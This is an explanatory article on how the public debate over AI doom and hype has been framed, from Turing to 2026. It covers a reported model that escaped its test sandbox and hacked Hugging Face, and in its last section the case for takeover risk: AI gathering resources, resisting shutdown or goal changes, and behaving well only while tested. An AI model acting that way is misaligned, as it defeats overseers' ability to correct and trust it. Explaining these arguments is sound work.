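# AI doom and AI hype: how the public debate over the risks of AI has been framed, and how the framing has shifted

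## What "doom" and "hype" mean, and who the parties are

The debate over AI doom and AI hype is about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, and how much of what people say about it should be believed. The debate is older than today's AI systems. In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested that thinking machines might eventually take control. The debate reached a mass audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

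"Doom" is the informal name for an outcome in which AI kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently powerless. "Hype" means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. The people in the debate do not divide into those who fear AI and those who think it is overhyped, although the two words are often treated as opposing positions.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving under the control of machines they cannot remove. Usage varies, and in *VET* the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) uses the term only for literal extinction and classifies mass harm from the misuse of AI as "catastrophic" risk. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as bias, surveillance, fraud, labour exploitation and harm to users.

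A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it close to 100%, according to Morris, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has said 10%, 20% and 50% at different times. Such numbers are hard to compare because speakers seldom have the same outcome, period or conditions in mind. The Anthropic safety researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was more specific than most and gave a ten-year limit. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to end humanity, but people also use it for those whose p(doom) is only 10%.

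Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so two people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

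Other terms describe the debate itself. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into fears. A columnist who accepts a start-up's claim that its software can replace every lawyer, and then laments the lost jobs, is writing criti-hype. Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading firms shape the rules to protect themselves, often against smaller rivals.

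### One break-in, three frames

To frame an issue is to choose, by how you describe it, what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. An event in July 2026 could be framed in very different ways. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". A flaw in the test environment let the model reach the internet. It then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's first account, the model was looking for the solutions to the test.

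CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes the hack as a loss of control, in which a model "went rogue" and hacked the firm "on its own". People who describe it that way will want a way to stop such systems. In the same week that OpenAI acknowledged the hack, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make developers keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

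Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, described the incident as corporate negligence. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), he compares OpenAI to a chemical company whose product has eaten through its container. He says people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, similarly told Straight Arrow that saying a model went rogue shifts the blame from the company to the model.

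In the third version, the affair is marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls it "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He sees it as part of a campaign that began in 2019, when OpenAI held back its early model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The campaign's stated message is that the technology is dangerous, which implies that it is also powerful and worth large investments. If this version is right, it makes sense to discount the announcement.

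None of these speakers denies the break-in. Thickstun himself grants that language models are getting good at finding security holes. The phrase "on its own" leaves out the instruction to behave like a hacker. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement and before it knew who was responsible, so the attack was not a public relations exercise, though OpenAI's presentation of it may have been. A speaker can also use more than one frame. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement a masterclass in branding and in the same post wondered why nobody was going to prison.

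### Two questions, four parties

Throughout the debate, people argue about how powerful AI will become and how soon, and about whether the result will be good or bad. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

Extinction warners hold that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity and that policy should act on this now. They consider AI "very powerful" and its result "quite possibly terrible". One of them, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Accelerationists agree that AI is powerful, but they hold that it is good and that slowing it is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known example.

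Present-harm critics hold that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful than it is and draws attention away from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, think that chatbots produce fluent text without understanding it, and that companies are already doing damage with them. Capability sceptics hold that current AI is weaker, or will spread more slowly, than either the people warning about it or the people selling it say. They disagree about whether AI is good or bad. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and are fairly calm about it, while the psychologist Gary Marcus is much gloomier.

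"Doom against hype" misdescribes these parties in two ways. First, a present-harm critic and a capability sceptic both reject an extinction warning, but the critic objects to its effect on public attention and the sceptic to its technical forecast. Proof that AI was advancing very fast would seriously weaken the sceptic's case, but the critic could still say that the harm to people now comes first. Second, a warner and an accelerationist are at opposite ends of any scale from doom to hype, yet both believe that AI will be very powerful, which the other two reject. This shared belief is one reason a sincere warning can also work as an advertisement.

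Some individuals also fit more than one group. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay in 2024 on the good that AI could do, which Morris lists under hype. In September 2026, he urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Two months later, his company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. The two positions are consistent if the result depends on what people do first, as Amodei seems to think.

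The parties also read the same document differently. In its prospectus for that share sale, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) made this warning its headline. Zvi Mowshowitz, a warner, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) passes quickly over the existential passages and focuses on those where Anthropic concedes that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and that risks to children may be acute.

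### The VET framework

Morris, who works at the University of Washington, has classified American media talk about AI in finer detail. Her framework, named for the initials of its three dimensions, sorts statements by valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is the attitude to AI, from very negative to very positive, including the effects people expect, the politics they attach to the technology and even the motives they ascribe to the machines. Effectiveness is how well a speaker thinks AI works, including how often it errs, how consistent it is and how it compares with people. Trajectory is speed, and Morris separates how fast the technology progresses from how fast people adopt it and how fast it changes things. A drug-discovery system might find candidates overnight, for example, but they might still have to wait years for patient trials.

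The combinations produce four common narratives. The last column, which is not part of Morris's scheme, shows which of the four parties is closest to each narrative.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Nearest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Rapid | Accelerationists |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Rapid | Extinction warners |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Present-harm critics, some capability sceptics |
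| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Other capability sceptics |

The top two rows fit well, but Denial fits badly because it groups Bender and Hanna with Marcus. Morris recognises this difference: Bender and Hanna reject the idea that any computer could be intelligent, whereas Marcus thinks the present technical approach will fail and favours systems that encode knowledge and logic explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor appear in two rows, because Morris cites a 2024 work of theirs among the sources of Denial and treats their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" as the model of Normalcy.

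She also finds a tension in Denial, which says both that AI does not work and that its rapid adoption will do harm. This seems less of a problem than she suggests, because a benefits office can do a great deal of harm with software that does not work. Much of what present-harm critics worry about is harm of this kind.

VET covers beliefs about AI's valence, effectiveness and trajectory, but not what a speaker wants done. The accelerationists' central claim, that slowing AI is the greater danger, is about policy, and the present-harm critics' central claim is about what other people say, so VET covers neither.

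VET also reflects a point of view. Morris offers it as a tool for teaching the public to spot exaggeration, and she argues that all four narratives exaggerate, including Normalcy. She thinks an earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues would probably have classed Normalcy as "balanced risk" and so treated it as the accurate view. Her evidence against Normalcy is Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which had found a large number of critical security flaws, and recent AI solutions to long-open problems in mathematics.

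### Where optimists and pessimists part

The parties' disagreement on each of the two questions could be about facts or about values. More data may settle a dispute about facts, but it will do little for one about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, tried to identify the kind of disagreement using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview series that features many AI researchers and executives. The study covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used language models to extract each guest's arguments about AI's risks. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

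The models broke every argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, this gave 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists, whether or not the two had met, and looked for premises on which they contradicted each other. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions. The last step was to pick out the root disagreements, which do not merely follow from others.

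Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, compared with the 28.6% expected from how often such premises occur. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Disputes over current facts were much rarer than expected (19.0% against 38.6%), and disputes over values were also rarer (11.1% against 16.6%). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

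Arguments about jobs broke down similarly, with forecasts alone making up nearly half of the roots. Arguments about AI companions were more often about values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

The "optimists" in this study belong to more than one party. Their most common argument on existential risk, made by ten speakers, was that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence. That argument is about how powerful AI will become. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people, not evolution, design it. This argument is about whether the result would be harmful, so someone who expects superintelligence next year could also make it.

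The finding on values needs some caution. Speakers leave values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the finding relies on what the models filled in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservation about 196, but they did not check which disagreements were the roots. One host also chose the guests. Still, Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their differences to forecasts and causal models.

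### Turns in the debate, 1951 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing suggests in a lecture that thinking machines might take control |
| 1965 | The mathematician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2021 | Bender, Gebru and two co-authors publish their paper on "stochastic parrots" |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks AI labs for a six-month pause |
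| 30 May 2023 | Hinton, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and hundreds of others put their names to a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor publish "AI as Normal Technology" |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says that its models broke into Hugging Face |
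| 10 September 2026 | Chivers reports that AI pioneers back an Anthropic researcher's extinction warning |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading, at a value that Moran puts at around $2 trillion |

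## Warnings and rebuttals before ChatGPT, 1951 to 2022

Turing spoke about the danger of thinking machines twice in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester, he argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". On BBC radio, he said people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that the species would still feel "greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, counts this broadcast among the origins of the idea of an artificial superintelligence. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes Turing as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

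Turing also acknowledged that the idea was not his own, since Samuel Butler had imagined machines superseding people in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing did not explain why a machine that people had built would act against them. Two scientists argued about that question nine years later in the journal *Science*.

### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular and reassuring belief that machines can only produce what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course.

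Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the program had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control".

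Wiener next argued that a machine may finish its job before people understand what it is doing, even if they could understand all of it given enough time. An off switch is little use if the operator does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position.

Wiener also warned that the purpose programmed into a machine may differ from what its owner wants. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt must be quite sure that its purpose is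 the one "which we really desire". He drew an analogy with slavery, in which masters want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is "not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

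Four years later, Samuel explained his view at greater length in an interview for *Fortune* magazine. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel attributed his losses at checkers to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected programs to rewrite their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines. This did not trouble him, because he thought people would remain in charge: they would first have to show the machines how to do these things, which would require a still greater understanding of their own.

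He granted one apparent exception, a machine that imitated the brain closely enough to act independently. He thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck also cites other people's estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is wrong, since Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each put the cost at about $10 billion.

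The two men partly talked past each other. Wiener's bottle factory needs no will of its own, since it does what its owner told it to do. Wiener feared what Samuel calls a subsidiary intention, a step that follows from the programmer's rules, when the programmer has not foreseen it. Samuel has the stronger argument about the slave, because a machine would have to want something to resist its master. But his assurance that control will keep pace with capability holds only if nobody can build a capable machine without understanding how it works. Today's language models are built the way he dismissed, as networks of artificial neurons that adjust their own connections, and their developers cannot fully explain how the models arrive at an answer.

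The press covered the quarrel much as it would now. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, by a project that collects old technology panics, reprints the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains are no threat. Reassurance then served a commercial interest, since IBM had computers to sell to nervous customers. Freethink also prints parts of an unpublished article that Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949. In it he already predicted factories with almost no workers, and machines that would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

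In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) recalls a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers and thought they would always be severely limited. Samuel accuses him of later developing "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and calls the fears largely unjustified. Yet in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report from the last months of his life, Wiener says that the danger of computers getting the upper hand is "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who do not grasp what machines can and cannot do, a view close to that of today's capability sceptics.

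### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the step on which many later warnings depend. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mainly about how the brain works, but people remember it for a short deduction. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

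The deduction shows that such a machine could improve on itself, but not by how much or how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the explosion may slow to a stop. People who debate recursive self-improvement still disagree about this.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the passage as a call to stop. In a 1959 IBM lecture, quoted on Stafforini's website, he said the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) expected the machines to cause unemployment and overpopulation but also to suggest the remedies. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI, a website about failed AI predictions, now lists as closed.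 He later changed his mind about the danger. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) cites a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should read "extinction".

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a new audience in 1993 with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quotes Good's deduction at length. Vinge thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

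### Promises and backlash

While Wiener and Good speculated about machines that were too powerful, their colleagues promised powerful machines and failed to deliver them. In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new theorem. Burck found that Simon still stood by this prediction in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997.

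Marvin Minsky of MIT told the same magazine that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He said they might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, or never if they loafed. A much bolder forecast, now widely repeated, comes from *Life* magazine, which quoted him in November 1970 as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, and that computers, once in control, might keep people as pets. Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, and histories of the field record his denial. The thirty-year forecast is a safer guide to what he thought, though it was also wrong, or at least too early.

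Burck's article also reports the psychologist Ulric Neisser's worry that people would use computers for social, military and moral decisions even though computers had shallow motives and no feelings. Neisser told him that a computer that thought like a person would be no more frightening than a person. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had just argued in *Science* that a machine's neat answers tempt people to give up responsibility for the decision. Burck found their case one-sided and based on supposition, and trusted competition to punish any firm that let a computer do its thinking. Critics who focus on AI's present harms make a similar argument about automated decisions and receive a similar response.

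Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made the most hostile attack on the promises in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a paper the RAND Corporation issued in 1965. Dreyfus saw early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He blamed the programs' method, which was to search through explicit options according to rules. A good chess player, he argued, is drawn to the part of the board that matters before counting out any moves, and people generally pick out what is essential and tolerate ambiguity without following a rule. More programming of the same kind would therefore not close the gap, any more than the alchemists' skill with mercury brought them closer to gold. He thought real progress would require a different sort of computer, more like the brain.

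Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, answered Dreyfus with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus's opponents were delighted when an MIT chess program beat him in 1967, but he had written about the programs of 1965 and said he had never claimed that a computer could not play chess. Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Its preface describes a public torn between hopes and fears about machines it mostly did not understand.

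In 1973 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's AI research, published a critical report it had commissioned from an outsider, Sir James Lighthill, a British specialist in fluid dynamics. Lighthill was content with automation for specific industrial tasks and with computer models of the brain, but he criticized the work meant to connect them, especially general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that succeeded on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively with the size of the problem. Britain then ended its support for AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, funding for machine translation had already mostly ended after an official committee reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

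Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, objected to some uses of AI on moral grounds. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought that such programs might treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to a computer even if it can do them.

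### The first modern wave

Warnings of catastrophe reached a wide public again in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which might be enough for intelligent robots. He worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-replicating machine or organism can spread from a single mistake. A small group with the right knowledge could make one without the rare materials or large plants that nuclear weapons need. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research.

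John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied within weeks to what they called "doom-and-gloom technofuturists". They said that Joy had extrapolated from the technology without considering how society would respond. Public resistance had already slowed genetically modified food, they argued, and other institutions would push back too. Joy had himself called for that kind of resistance, so their reply is a stronger objection to his forecast than to his proposal.

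The next wave of warnings began in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people would be very hard to control, and that the work on controlling it had to be done before anyone built it. In August Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at MIT, he compared building it to "summoning the demon". In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

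Such warnings can become starker when others repeat them. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes an earlier article by Hawking and three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, as saying that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". The quotation omits the condition that follows in the original sentence, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

The open letter of January 2015 was milder than any of these. The Future of Life Institute circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Hawking, Musk and more than 150 others were among the first to sign. Its four paragraphs do not mention extinction. The letter emphasizes the possible end of disease and poverty, refers to "potential pitfalls" and calls for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". Loss of control to a superintelligence appears only in the accompanying research agenda,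 alongside self-driving cars, privacy and jobs. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, wanted wording both sides could agree on, and he got the signature of Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was giving the field a bad name. The BBC nevertheless reported in its headline that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI had been growing for some years in coverage by *The New York Times*.

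Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in December 2015 he founded OpenAI with Musk and others.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known rebuttal to this wave of warnings in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that the problem might be real one day but was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now. He thought AI's effect on jobs deserved the attention instead. Russell answered in later talks that people were already building the rocket to Mars and had not considered what they would breathe on arrival, meaning that safety work could not wait until the danger was near.

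### What did the experts believe?

By 2016 both sides were claiming the support of AI researchers. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked one question of 193 senior researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article ran under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

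He also attacked the survey Bostrom relied on. Bostrom and Vincent Müller had pooled 170 replies from four groups, including people at a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Only 29 of the replies came from their list of the 100 most-cited researchers.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when respondents expected superintelligence, not whether they were worried about it. Someone who expected it in thirty years and feared it would have chosen "more than 25 years". They also said that he had passed over the part of the earlier survey that asked about consequences, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

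Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and Etzioni's headline claimed something his data could not show. His complaint about the sample does have some merit. On average, all respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an 18% chance of existential catastrophe, while the most-cited researchers gave 8%. But even 8% is a high chance of humanity ending, and it is hard to describe people who give that figure as unconcerned.

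### Two communities

Meanwhile, other researchers were collecting evidence of harm from systems already in use. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black people as higher risk, against 23% of white people. The company that sold the software replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

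People working on fairness, accountability and transparency had their own conference from 2018 and drew mostly on civil rights law and social science. Those working on long-term safety had Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Russell's centre at Berkeley and donors who worried about extinction. The AI scholar Kate Crawford had already written in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that hand-wringing over an existential threat was a distraction from the discrimination in existing systems.

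A paper about language models made the divide much more visible. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who by 2020 jointly headed Google's ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The four objected to the energy and money that ever larger models consume, and to training data scraped from the internet, which over-represents dominant views and is too large for anyone to check. They also argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and that its fluency leads readers to imagine a mind behind the text.

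In November 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper came out the following month.

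Many present-harm critics took the affair as proof that a company would not tolerate criticism of its main product, and that fears about a distant superintelligence were safer to voice there than objections to its current models. One dismissal is weak evidence for the second conclusion. But the paper had correctly predicted how people would respond to fluent text. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Gebru and Mitchell wrote in *The Washington Post* that they had warned Google this would happen. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

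## The case that AI could end humanity, and how it has been put since 2023

Most of the argument that AI could end humanity was made before ChatGPT appeared. Wiener described machines that do what their owners ask for instead of what those owners want, Good described a machine that designs its own successor, and Bostrom combined the two ideas in *Superintelligence*. Since 2023, the people who make this argument have changed their audience and their demands far more than their reasons.

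### The argument and the objections to it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI could cause extinction. People could use it to kill, for example by having it design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. In 2022 researchers showed that software for finding medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Alternatively, AI systems could pursue goals of their own that conflict with human survival. People who warn of extinction worry about both, but they write mostly about systems with their own goals. Their argument about such systems has five premises.

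The case that AI could end humanity begins with the claim that AI may come to exceed people at every kind of thinking. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the case on behalf of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They see no ceiling at the human level, because the birth canal limits the size of a human brain, whereas a company can add more computers. They also expect weak systems to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and strong ones to be far beyond people, so they doubt that AI will stay near the level of the best scientists for long.

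The usual objection is that progress will stall. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. But Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI within 30 years would still be a huge problem. If the case doesn't depend on imminence, one disappointing model doesn't refute it, but it is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the premise.

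People who share the worry have raised a more awkward objection. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter argued that a period in which AI roughly matches people at broad skills such as software engineering "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". People could use that time to study these systems and put them to work on safety before anything much smarter existed. MIRI replies that the period will probably be short.

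A system cleverer than people would be harmless if it shared their goals, so those who warn of extinction also have to show that its goals may differ. MIRI argues that software would have goals because solving a problem over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. A system that runs a building project for a year, for example, has to notice obstacles and find ways round them. Companies are trying to build such systems because they are useful.

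An AI's goals could be wrong because an instruction can leave out something its owner cares about, as in Wiener's bottle factory. With today's methods, developers do not write the goal down. They train a network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she doubted a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Chatbots are some evidence for her view, since they usually grasp what a user means and seldom take a request as literally as Wiener's factory did. People who warn of extinction reply that a system can understand a value without sharing it, just as people know that evolution shaped sex for reproduction and still use contraception. That reply shows that a very intelligent system could lack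 human values. To argue that it probably will, they rely on the claim that training is too crude to instil those values.

Almost any goal would give an AI system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, even if it neither hated people nor feared death. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would share similar instrumental goals, which are the ones that help them achieve their final goals. A system whose final goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with extra computers, and none if someone shuts it down. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would prove fewer theorems.

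But a reason to acquire resources can be outweighed. Stealing computers may be more trouble than it is worth, and a system with a small task and a deadline may have no use for them. Seeking more resources is also very different from planning to take over the world. People who warn of the danger answer that stealing becomes easier as systems become more capable, and that companies are building agents for long, open-ended work. The Hugging Face break-in fits the premise, since it was apparently a step towards passing a test, but it is a weaker example because the model had been instructed to hack.

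Developers might catch a dangerous goal in time if they could check a system's goals, but they cannot yet do this reliably. Tests show only how a system behaves while it is being tested, and a system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it ends, whatever its goals. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot determine its goals from what they find.

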